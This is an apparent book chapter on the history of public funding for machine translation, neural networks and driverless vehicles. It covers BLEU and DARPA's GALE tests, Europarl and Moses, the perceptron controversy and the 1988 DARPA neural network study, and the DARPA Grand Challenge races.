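Testing translation was slow. For the January 1994 test, thirty people each made an average of 769 judgments in a day. BLEU, which IBM researchers developed with DARPA support, replaced the judges with a count. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, started from the idea that a good machine translation is close to a professional human one. The program counts how many of the machine's single words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the human version:

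BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on. The length penalty is 1 unless the machine's output is too short. A word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the human version, so a program can't score well by repeating "the".

Suppose the human translation is "the minister will visit the new port on Friday". System A writes "harbour" instead of "port" and gets everything else right. System B writes "Monday" instead of "Friday".

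| Matches | System A ("harbour") | System B ("Monday") |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Three-word runs | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Four-word runs | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0.86 |

System B would send the reader to the port on the wrong day, but it gets the higher score because its mistake comes at the end and breaks fewer runs of matching words. BLEU reduces this problem by comparing the output with several human translations and adding up matches over hundreds of sentences. Papineni and colleagues tested it on three commercial programs and two human translators working from Chinese, and it ranked all five in the same order as human judges did.

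Researchers soon began tuning their systems to score well on BLEU. In DARPA's TIDES newsletter (2003), Och described adjusting a Chinese-English system to maximise BLEU directly. Its score rose from 11.3 to 17.2 per cent, but its word error rate, measured against human translations, worsened from 68.3 to 76.1 per cent. Och warned that a system could learn to exploit weaknesses in a measure without translating any better. Human judges would have had to decide whether the adjusted system was an improvement.

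### GALE

GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) followed in 2005. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies, and threatened to drop the worst one each year. The programme manager, Joseph Olive, thought BLEU was useful for research, but his slides in *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006) describe it as insensitive to accuracy and biased towards statistical systems. GALE instead had human editors change each machine translation as little as possible until it had the right meaning. DARPA then counted the errors much as it did in speech recognition, except that moving a whole phrase counted as one error. Accuracy was 100 per cent minus the error rate. In one of Olive's examples, the machine called the Iraqi city of Baquba "the city of penalty". Editors needed 11 changes for 33 words, so the accuracy was 67 per cent.

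DARPA estimated that the best systems at the start of the programme were 55 per cent accurate on text, and it wanted 75 per cent after one year and 95 per cent after five. The teams largely met the first target, and The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reported that DARPA kept all three teams. Chinese was harder, and Language Log's *HTER* (2008) describes disappointing scores on Chinese news, for which the target was 75 per cent, compared with 80 for Arabic. The teams had to reach these levels on 90 per cent of the material, so a good average was not enough. BBN found that human translators were also less accurate with Chinese. In the last year of the programme, the company hoped to reach 90 per cent, still below the original goal.

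The systems were useful well before they were accurate, because analysts mainly needed to know which documents deserved a proper translation. By May 2005, staff at US Central Command were using BBN's earlier software on 5,000 Arabic documents a week and sending only 300 to human translators. DARPA therefore got practical value from translations that were too rough for the Commission's main purpose, producing official documents.

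### Which way to translate

Ken Church tells a story about a Microsoft colleague who was asked at a conference why he worked on translation out of English when much of the field worked on translation into English. The colleague put his hand to his ear and suggested that the American government wanted to listen to what the rest of the world was saying, while Microsoft wanted to sell products to it.

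DARPA mostly funded translation into English. Candide, Pangloss, Lingstat and the systems in the TIDES and GALE translation tests all translated into English. The first published tests of BLEU covered translation into English from Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. The main exceptions were devices for soldiers who had to talk to local people. DARPA's Phraselator, which American troops used in Afghanistan, recognised an English phrase and played a recorded translation.

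### Europarl, EuroMatrix and Moses

The European Parliament published its debates in all the official languages, and Philipp Koehn, a German computer scientist who later worked at the University of Edinburgh, compiled them into Europarl, a collection of matching sentences of the kind Eurotra had neglected. He used it to train statistical systems for all 110 translation directions among the eleven official languages of the time, whereas Eurotra's teams had not finished 72 modules in a decade.

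The Commission then funded EuroMatrix and its successor, EuroMatrixPlus, which aimed to cover all pairs of EU languages. These projects supported Moses, a free program that let users train a translation system for any language pair if they had enough translated text. Translation companies and the Commission used it. Moses also owed a lot to the United States, because its developers did much of the early work at another Johns Hopkins workshop, relied on GIZA++ and received some American public money.

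By 2005, work on translation into English had mixed with work on translation between European languages. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL 2005) announced a translation contest and gave entrants free software and matching text from Europarl. The first contest covered only translation into English, but later ones covered both directions.

Europarl was probably the Commission's and Parliament's most valuable contribution to machine translation, though neither institution had planned it as research. Both employed translators because the law required it, and Candide had benefited from a similar legal requirement in Canada. Governments thus steered translation research partly by deciding which languages their own staff had to publish in.

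### Neural translation

In 2014 researchers at Google and the University of Montreal showed that a neural network could translate a whole sentence without separate word-matching and language models. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and phrase-based statistical systems like Moses were soon out of date. DARPA and the Commission had spent much of the previous decade funding improvements to those systems, and neither had planned this change.

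Some of the funders' work carried over to neural translation. The 2014 results were for English to French and used data from the contest that had grown out of the 2005 one. Researchers trained their systems on matching text from parliaments and measured progress with BLEU. Och, whose research DARPA had funded, had led the development of Google's earlier statistical translator. Public money had helped create the data and the measure and had supported some of the researchers, but the neural method came mostly from elsewhere. Companies would very likely have adopted neural translation without either funder, though they would have had less data to train on and fewer results to compare it with.

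DARPA's preference for translating into English was much less lasting. It had a strong effect while each language pair needed its own system and data, but hardly any once a single neural network could learn many languages at once. What such a network learns from one pair helps with others, so a new direction no longer needs its own set of rules. In 2025 and 2026, companies' general-purpose language models translate in both directions between dozens of languages, including pairs that no funder chose.

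### Languages with little text

Language coverage still varies a lot, and the number of speakers does not explain it. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but DARPA's researchers had no Hindi translation system to start from when the agency gave them a month to build tools for the language in June 2003. USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Researchers Build Machine Translation System* reports that almost every Hindi website stored its letters differently, so the teams first had to convert them all to one format. They had four translation systems after 29 days.

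DARPA had rehearsed the exercise in March with Cebuano, which about a quarter of people in the Philippines speak. Nine teams collected more than a million words of matching text in ten days and built five rough translation systems. DARPA was practising for emergencies, so it had no particular reason to keep improving Cebuano translation afterwards. Short programmes like this can create a first system for a neglected language, but someone still has to produce good text in it for years.

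The EU's translators produce matching texts in its official languages. Maltese has only about half a million speakers, but the EU has built up a large, steadily growing body of translated Maltese text since Malta joined in 2004. Many African and Asian languages with far more speakers have nothing similar, and company models still translate them less reliably. For a small language, official EU status has probably done more for machine translation than any research programme.

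## Funding for neural networks before 2012

Researchers began building neural networks in the 1950s, decades before they overtook statistical methods in machine translation after 2014. A neural network is a machine or program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections. The US Navy paid for the most famous early network, and DARPA ran a neural network programme for eight years from 1988. The record is therefore more mixed than a common version of the history, in which governments gave neural networks little money for decades while paying for rule-based AI, and so held back the method that eventually worked.

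### The Navy's perceptron

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his design for a learning machine called the perceptron. The Office of Naval Research funded his team and presented the project to the press in Washington that July. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

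*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, reports that Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it squares that appeared on the left or right of its field of view. After training, it got the side right in 97 trials out of 100. Marshall Yovits, the Navy official responsible for the grant, told Olazaran that the publicity was welcome because a government office has to show the public what it is doing if it wants to keep its support. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

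The machine, the Mark 1, filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 units in the middle and eight output units. Each unit multiplied each signal it received by the strength of that connection, added up the results, and fired if the total reached a threshold. The wiring from the sensors to the middle units was random. Only the connections from the middle units to the outputs could change, and small electric motors turned the knobs that set their strength.

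To train the machine, someone showed it a picture and checked the output. If the answer was wrong, the connections shifted slightly towards producing the right one. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if some setting of the connections would sort all the pictures correctly, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. The proof did not cover cases where no such setting existed.

The perceptron classified pictures as similar when they activated many of the same sensors, so it found no similarity between a square on the left and a square on the right. It could learn to tell left from right, but it could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if they had appeared on either side at random.

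### What one layer cannot compute

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a function that a single-layer network cannot compute. It describes a hall light with a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

Suppose a single unit has to control the light. Each switch sends a 1 if it is up and a 0 if it is down. The connections have strengths *a* and *b*, and the unit turns the light on if the total reaches a threshold *t*. The unit has to meet four conditions:

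- With both switches down, the total is 0 and the light must stay off, so *t* is more than 0.
- With only the first switch up, the light must come on, so *a* is at least *t*.
- With only the second switch up, the light must come on, so *b* is at least *t*.
- With both switches up, the light must go off, so *a* + *b* is less than *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each at least *t*, their sum is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive. The last condition therefore cannot be met, however much training is done. Strengths of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 do work for a light that comes on only when both switches are up.

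An extra unit between the switches and the light solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both switches are up, and it connects to the output unit with a strength of −2. Each switch also connects directly to the output unit with a strength of 1, and the output threshold is 0.5. With one switch up, the total is 1 and the light comes on. With both up, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the light goes off. Rosenblatt's machine had units in the middle, but their wiring was random, so it would have a useful one only by luck.

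Researchers knew early on that single-layer networks were limited. J. K. Hawkins explained the limits in a 1961 review, with exclusive-or as an example, and pointed out that more layers would remove them. But nobody had a general rule for training more than one layer. When the output is wrong, the trainer knows which way the output should have gone, but not what the hidden units should have done. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections. Two others, which he found especially baffling, were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations between objects.

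Two other American groups ran into the same difficulty. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University developed a training rule for a single layer independently of Rosenblatt. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in extending it to more layers. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, built a machine called Minos and failed at the same point.

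### Did the 1969 book stop the money?

Marvin Minsky of MIT had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined him at MIT, and they set out to prove what single-layer machines could not do. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* showed, for example, that such machines have great trouble telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

Minsky and Papert were open about wanting to influence funding. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and did not seem to be making progress. Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky were partly motivated by seeing money and effort wasted on attempts to put such networks to practical use.

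Most of the money and researchers had left neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Widrow's interest dropped around 1965 or 1966, when his training rule began to work very well for antennas that tune out interference. SRI gave up on Minos, its neural network machine, at about the same time. Rosen remembered that "research money was running out" and that each small advance was getting harder. His group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it Lisp, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a mobile robot called Shakey. Some of the people whose approval the group needed disliked perceptrons.

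Rosenblatt continued his research but could not get the large grant he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI research at the Office of Naval Research after Yovits left, told Olazaran that his office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt got nothing on that scale from ARPA or the NSF, and Denicoff was sure that this happened "well before" Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He thought Rosenblatt offered good traditional science but not the large practical benefits that officials were asking for at a time when federal research budgets had stopped growing quickly.

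Denicoff and Yovits were defending their own decisions more than twenty years later, so their accounts may be biased. But the movements of the Stanford and SRI groups support the dates Denicoff and Yovits gave, and people in those groups had no reason to protect the Navy.

Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave a different explanation at a memorial for Rosenblatt, who died in a sailing accident in 1971. O'Brien called Rosenblatt a victim of the Mansfield Amendment and said that hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt in his last years, although Congress's auditors found that it cut little military research overall. It cannot explain why he failed to get money for a bigger perceptron in the mid-1960s. Some of the money O'Brien remembered may also have been for other work, since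 Rosenblatt was by then running memory experiments on rats.

Minsky's arguments could have hurt neural network research before he published them as a book. He was well connected at ARPA's favourite laboratories, he had published his main objections in 1961, and SRI had hired him as a consultant a couple of times. Olazaran thinks these arguments contributed significantly to the crisis of the mid-1960s. He also argues that symbolic AI, the approach built on rules and logic, won because its supporters had stronger allies, and that extending the book's results from single-layer networks to multilayer ones was not inevitable.

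Minsky and Papert had proved theorems about single-layer networks, but they had only what they called an "intuitive judgement" that more layers would not help. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block disagreed in a 1970 review, arguing that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored. But the technical failure was real. Olazaran's interviews show that Widrow and Rosen badly wanted multilayer networks to work and stopped because they could not train them.

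Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* probably mattered more after 1969, because it gave funders a respectable reason not to reconsider neural networks. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He was exaggerating, since a few researchers continued, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work moved closer to biology and psychology. But by one estimate DARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, so researchers it did not favour had few other sources of funding.

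DARPA's own account, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), says that Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem, "whereupon" DARPA largely abandoned neural networks. This needs some correction, because "abandoned" implies that DARPA had once been a serious supporter, and it had never funded Rosenblatt.

### DARPA's study of 1988

Neural networks regained attention in the mid-1980s, after researchers found a practical way to train several layers. The method, backpropagation, which several groups published in similar forms in 1986, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The program can then adjust every connection, including those leading into hidden units, to reduce the error. Backpropagation needs units with graded outputs, because the output of an all-or-nothing unit doesn't show how close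 the unit was to switching.

According to a survey that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned Widrow's 1963 work. Nobody had recognised Widrow in the audience, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager who worked on recognising military targets, commissioned the Lincoln Laboratory study in 1987. He cited a San Diego conference that had attracted almost 2,000 people, new projects in the armed services, and the promotion of national programmes in Europe and Japan. Fear of foreign competition had also helped DARPA win support for Strategic Computing a few years earlier.

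The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988 and heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. Widrow directed it, and its technical consultants were leading neural network researchers, such as Grossberg and the physicist John Hopfield. They knew the subject better than anyone, but they also stood to gain if DARPA started spending. Even so, the findings were fairly sober. Researchers described 77 applications, and only four were in use:

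- a program that assessed loan applicants
- a monitor for a production line making fluorescent light bulbs
- a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words
- a device that stabilised signals on long-distance telephone lines

The telephone device was probably the biggest commercial success of the four. It consisted of a single unit and grew out of work that Widrow's rule made possible after he left neural networks. All four ran on personal computers.

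Other demonstrations were promising but used very little data. One network learned to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, which is useful for finding mines. It trained on 104 echoes and correctly identified 90 per cent of another 104, about as well as trained people. Another network recognised vowels as accurately as the best conventional program, using about 330 recorded sounds for training and testing combined.

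Lincoln Laboratory blamed the lack of applications mainly on too little money and inadequate computers. It estimated that available machines could process about ten million connections a second, while a fly's nervous system handles about a billion. It warned that the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness" without better hardware. It admitted that nobody knew how long large networks would take to train, and that the training time might cancel out the labour they were supposed to save.

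The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Widrow had wanted about five times as much, according to a trade newspaper that Olazaran quotes. Lupo told a conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million.

Reports differ on how long that money was meant to last. Olazaran gives 28 months, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described a two-year "seed grant" programme, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported 17 months. DARPA was therefore giving neural networks between about $14 million a year (over 28 months) and $23 million a year (over 17 months). This was about 29 to 48 per cent of the $49 million a year in the proposal, and DARPA had not committed itself to the rest.

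Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said the belief was that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and that the theory was not good enough to support it. Companies later spent billions of dollars on a very similar idea. DARPA planned to test the belief by comparing neural networks with conventional methods on tasks such as recognising speech and military targets, while also paying for theory and for special hardware.

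By 1989 the NSF, NASA, the US Navy, the US Air Force and the National Institutes of Health all had neural network programmes. The European Community started one called BRAIN and added two projects, Annie and Pygmalion, under ESPRIT. West Germany's programme, which began in 1988, was the largest of any European government.

### The decline of the 1990s

DARPA extended its programme to eight years. Alspector and Dietterich write that the programme's tests showed neural networks to be clearly superior for recognising speech, military targets and sonar signals. They are not neutral, since DARPA supported their history, and Alspector designed neural network chips and sat on one of the 1988 study's panels. Their claim also fits poorly with speech recognition, where most of DARPA's researchers stayed with hidden Markov models.

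DARPA helped several groups build chips designed for neural networks, including two at Intel and one at a start-up called Adaptive Solutions. Some were analog, representing connection strengths as continuous electrical quantities instead of digits. Lincoln Laboratory had expected special chips to process up to a trillion connections a second within a few years. But ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook the special ones, much as ordinary computers had overtaken Japan's logic machines.

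Neural networks also faced stronger competition from support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples and came with mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. Alspector and Dietterich describe them as a product of the theoretical work on neural networks in those years. Support vector machines and other statistical methods dominated machine learning from the 1990s until about 2010. With the data and computers they had, researchers could usually train neural networks with only two layers of connections, and in practice these networks were often no better than competing methods.

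Unlike the decline of the 1960s, this one came after funders on three continents had given neural networks a proper trial. Researchers then turned to methods that were easier to understand and often worked just as well. Some company researchers kept working on neural networks. A group at AT&T built a five-layer network to read handwritten characters and published a full account of it in 1998. Its design was very similar to that of the networks that later came to dominate computer vision.

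DARPA ran a programme called Learning Applied to Ground Robots in the 2000s, and in 2009 it began a Deep Learning programme specifically for networks with many layers. The best example of such a network at the time dated from 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train one a layer at a time. Alspector and Dietterich write that DARPA's investment "bore fruit" after a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But they offer no evidence that DARPA paid for the winning network, and a programme that began only three years earlier is unlikely to have been the main cause. The programme does show that DARPA was funding deep learning before the ImageNet result.

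### Refusal or neglect?

ARPA and the NSF deliberately turned Rosenblatt down for a large project in the 1960s, and the Navy deliberately kept his grants small. Officials had reasons at the time, and Yovits still thought in 1989 that a large machine "would have been pointless". DARPA also deliberately chose $33 million over $390 million, but it did so to run a trial first, a sensible approach to an unproven method.

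In the 1970s, DARPA seems to have neglected neural networks more by default than by decision. There is no sign that anyone there weighed them against the alternatives each year. The agency was already committed to the symbolic laboratories, whose researchers had the computers, the students and the reputation. Minsky and Papert's book confirmed a choice that most people had already made. A small, regular grant for research on training multilayer networks would have cost DARPA almost nothing, but the existing laboratories had no incentive to suggest it.

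### Would more money have brought deep learning forward?

The best argument that continued funding would have sped up neural network research starts with the 25 years between Hawkins's review and the publication of backpropagation. By 1961 researchers knew they needed a rule for training hidden units, and finding one took mathematics, not expensive machines. Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, but by the 1970s only a handful of people remained in the field. If a few dozen had stayed, one of them might well have found a workable rule ten years earlier, and the next generation would have started with better tools and more experience.

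Funders could also have paid for data, as DARPA did for speech. A large collection of labelled photographs in the 1990s might have shown the strengths of networks like AT&T's much sooner.

From 1988, neural network research had backpropagation, enthusiastic researchers and money from several governments, but it did not achieve a breakthrough. Researchers were still training networks on hundreds of examples, whereas the ImageNet contest later provided 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. Before the web, there was no cheap way to collect that many photographs, and a computer of 1988 could not have done much with them.

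By a rough calculation, a network that trains in a day on a graphics chip from 2020 would have taken almost 1,400 years on the hardware of 1988. Alspector and Dietterich's history gives the 2020 chip's speed as ten trillion operations a second. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip can process about five trillion connections a second, 500,000 times Lincoln Laboratory's estimate for 1988. Even if the chips of 2012 had only a twentieth of the 2020 chip's speed, a day's training on one would have taken the 1988 machine nearly 70 years.

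Special hardware would not have made an early start on neural networks practical. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that silicon was too expensive. Early computers saved money by reusing one small arithmetic unit, whereas a neural network needs many connections working at once. In the 1990s, DARPA paid for special chips that were soon obsolete, which supports this argument. Koch and Peterson also attribute deep learning's victory to data and computing power rather than to any major new idea.

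The argument that funding made little difference is stronger for the 2012 breakthrough itself. More money in the 1970s would probably have produced backpropagation some years earlier, and more money in the 1990s could have produced larger data sets. But when deep networks clearly surpassed other methods depended mostly on fast, cheap chips, which no AI funder controlled. Earlier support might have brought the breakthrough forward to 2009 or 2010, but it seems very unlikely that it could have done so by 1990.

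## DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles and rescue robots

Driverless vehicles needed fast, cheap computers as much as neural networks did. In the 1980s, DARPA and several European governments funded research on driverless vehicles through ordinary contracts and grants. In 2004, DARPA instead offered $1 million to whoever built the driverless vehicle that crossed a desert fastest.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

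The Autonomous Land Vehicle, the army's part of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, was an eight-wheeled truck with a fibreglass shelter on its back for the computers and generators. It used a colour camera to look for the road and a laser scanner to measure the distance to anything within 20 metres.

In the 1970s, a robot cart at Stanford took about ten minutes to travel each metre, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). DARPA wanted its vehicle to drive on roads at 10 kilometres an hour in 1985 and 80 kilometres an hour by 1990. The vehicle averaged 3 kilometres an hour over one kilometre in 1985 and 10 kilometres an hour over four kilometres in 1986, and it reached a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour in 1987.

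In August 1987 the team began testing it across rough country, where it reached up to 5 kilometres an hour and completed about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 kilometres an hour. The team had chosen routes free of obstacles under two or three feet high, which the vehicle could not detect, so the results were a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ground.

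On roads, the Autonomous Land Vehicle's vision software distinguished road from verge by colour, and engineers had to retune it by hand for different roads and conditions. Carnegie Mellon University, whose driving research DARPA also funded, developed ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of human driving, but it came too late for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. By 1991 ALVINN could steer at more than 80 kilometres an hour, although a person still had to control the speed.

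### Dickmanns and Prometheus

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the armed forces university in Munich, started on the same problem in the late 1970s without knowing of any American work. He had noticed that microprocessors became about ten times faster every four or five years. At that rate they would be a million times faster in under thirty years, and the computer market would pay for their development. Dickmanns (2015) writes in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that this convinced him computers would eventually interpret video as fast as a camera produced it.

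Dickmanns could also start earlier because his computer analysed only a small part of each image. Most other groups analysed whole images, which could take seconds or even minutes each. Dickmanns's computer kept a running estimate of the road's curve and the vehicle's position, and used it to predict where the edges of the road would appear in the next image. It then searched for them in up to six small windows, covering about a tenth of a small video image. If an edge was slightly off its predicted position, the computer corrected its estimate and predicted again. At ten images a second, a vehicle doing 36 kilometres an hour moves only one metre between images, so the predictions were rarely far out.

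German public money supported this work for years before a carmaker did. The university's start-up funds paid for a five-ton van, and the research ministry and the German Science Foundation paid for research on interpreting moving scenes. Daimler-Benz approached Dickmanns after his first publications and began a joint project with him in 1986.

The much larger Prometheus project ran from 1987 to 1995. The University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project* gives its funding as €749 million, which covered radio links between cars, traffic information and aids for human drivers as well as driverless cars. Carmakers from six countries led the project, and each country paid for its own participants. Dickmanns writes that senior car industry managers accepted automated driving as an official goal only in 1991, after seeing demonstrations in Turin. According to CAISOR's *Prometheus Project* (2005),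 a Swedish group working on vehicle autonomy mostly withdrew when the directors of the Swedish branch switched to very short-term goals halfway through the project.

At the final demonstration near Paris in 1994, Dickmanns's car VaMP and its Daimler-Benz twin drove more than 1,000 kilometres in normal motorway traffic with guests on board, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. They followed other vehicles, and changed lanes by themselves once the safety driver approved by switching on the indicator. The next year VaMP drove more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark, about 95 per cent of it without help.

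*Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's project website, gives the drive's top speed as 180 kilometres an hour and its longest uninterrupted stretch as about 160 kilometres. Earlier in 1995, a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip of more than 5,000 kilometres across the United States, but a person controlled its speed throughout.

VaMP often failed at roadworks. Germany marks temporary lanes there with yellow lines that override the white ones, and VaMP's cameras were black and white. Motorways were also the easiest case, with no junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. In his 1997 survey, *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns judged that city traffic was still too complicated for the available computers.

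Europe probably had the best driverless cars in the world in 1995, but its carmakers were not trying to sell them. The vision equipment cost more than the car, and Daimler-Benz decided to develop simpler driver aids. Its partnership with Dickmanns ended in 1996, and he continued with German and American military partners.

### A prize instead of a contract

In its defence law for 2001, the US Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The law used the phrase "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle steered by a soldier over radio might have counted. Congress had also authorised DARPA to pay up to $10 million a year in cash prizes for research with military uses. Any contest worth more than $1 million needed approval from a senior Pentagon official.

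In 2003, DARPA decided to use this power for driverless vehicles. DARPA believed that a small number of research groups were solving hard problems with very slow vehicles and counting on better computers to speed them up later. It wanted average speeds of 15 to 20 miles an hour. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) says the agency also hoped to attract people who would not normally work on a Defense Department problem.

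DARPA barred federal agencies from entering the 2004 race and teams from spending federal money on it, though government employees could take part in their own time. DARPA's *Rules* offered only one prize, with no guarantee of a government contract afterwards. For the 2005 race, team leaders had to be American citizens, and teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract.

The teams and their sponsors paid for the vehicles. Stanford's supporters in 2005 included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm, Red Bull and Android, a start-up that Google bought that year. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the 2005 race had cost it about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize. About four fifths of DARPA's money went on running the event, including visits to 118 teams, a tracking network and 30 pickup trucks to follow the robots.

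The 43 teams that reached the semi-final had more than 1,000 members, who gave much of their own time. If each member worked 500 hours, valued at $50 an hour, their labour was worth $25 million. The hours and the hourly value are guesses, but the teams almost certainly spent more than DARPA did.

DARPA had paid most of the groups in its speech tests whether they won or lost, but the team that came second in its desert race for driverless vehicles got no prize money.

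### Three races

Fifteen teams qualified for the first race, a 142-mile drive through the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. Two withdrew before the start. One vehicle circled the wrong way in the starting area, another hit a wall, and a third flipped over on its first sharp turn. A football-sized rock stopped the third-place vehicle. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, 7.4 miles, before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on an embankment.

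After every team failed to finish the 2004 Grand Challenge, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said that it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", according to Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup* (2004). He said the aim had been to spark interest. That explanation was convenient given the result, but applications for the next race did rise from 106 to 195, 160 of them from new teams.

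The second race, on 8 October 2005, covered 132 miles of desert for a prize of $2 million. Five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the first of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles. The fifth finisher, a huge truck called TerraMax, took nearly 13 hours of driving, over the ten-hour limit. It had to stop overnight because DARPA's staff could not safely follow it in the dark.

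The longest distance a vehicle drove rose from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months. This was a big improvement, but smaller than the distances suggest, because the 2004 course had steep mountain bends within its first eight miles, whereas the 2005 course started on a dry lake bed and had its narrow mountain pass at the end.

DARPA moved the third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, to a mock city on an air force base in California. Vehicles had to drive 60 miles in under six hours while merging into traffic, crossing busy junctions and obeying traffic laws. DARPA also changed the terms by offering teams with good proposals up to $1 million for development (DARPA, 2006). WardsAuto's *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge* (2006) reported that 11 teams were in the funded group and another 78 had applied without funding.

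| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Prizes paid | DARPA money for building vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, desert | 142 miles | 15 | 0 | None | None |
| 2005, desert | 132 miles | 23 | 5 | $2 million | None |
| 2007, mock city | 60 miles | 11 | 6 | $3.5 million | Up to $1 million each for 11 teams |

Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won $2 million in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge. Stanford's Junior came second and a Virginia Tech car came third. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged the driving using copies of the California driver handbook.

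Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were among the 11 funded teams. DARPA may have spent about three times as much on development contracts as on prizes in 2007, so that year's race is much weaker evidence that prizes work than the 2005 race. Most teams probably couldn't afford to build a car that could handle traffic for only a chance of winning.

### How Stanley found the road

Two hours before the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team a computer file of the route. The file listed 2,935 points, with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit along the way. Thrun et al. point out in *Stanley* that the vehicles therefore did not have to plan their overall route. They had to find the road within the corridor and avoid obstacles at speed.

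Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, treated the contest as a software problem. The team's vehicle, Stanley, was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser scanners, a colour camera and radar on its roof, and six computers in the boot.

A bouncing car makes laser measurements unreliable. If a laser measures the ground 25 metres ahead and the computer's estimate of the car's tilt is wrong by half a degree, the ground will appear about 22 centimetres too high or too low (25 metres × tan 0.5°). Software that treats any step of more than 15 centimetres as an obstacle will then detect one on a flat road.

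Stanley's software allowed for this by estimating how much error could have built up between two measurements, based on the time between them. It marked an obstacle only if the difference in height was very probably real. Someone drove Stanley over safe ground, and the program adjusted the numbers in this calculation itself, assuming that anything the wheels had crossed was drivable. This removed almost all the false obstacles.

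Stanley's lasers were also reliable only to roughly 25 metres, which was too short for high speeds. A car that can brake at 3 metres per second per second on loose ground needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour, and about 41 metres from 35. The camera could see much further, but a desert road changes colour with the dust, the light and the surface.

Stanley's program solved this by locating in the camera image the patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be safe, and learning its colours. It looked for similar colours further ahead. Stanley could go faster if the road seemed clear, and otherwise slowed to a speed at which the lasers were enough. The program kept relearning the colours as Stanley drove, so nobody had to retune it when gravel gave way to dry mud. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's engineers had done such retuning by hand.

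Others had used learning for driving before Stanford. ALVINN had learned from a human driver more than ten years earlier, and DARPA was at the time funding learned road-finding in a separate programme for ground robots. Stanford's team also tested extensively, and had a complete prototype driving in real desert from December 2004. Carnegie Mellon relied more on detailed maps, and its staff refined the route during the two hours before the start. Stanford's 11-minute lead after almost seven hours is too small to show that its approach was better.

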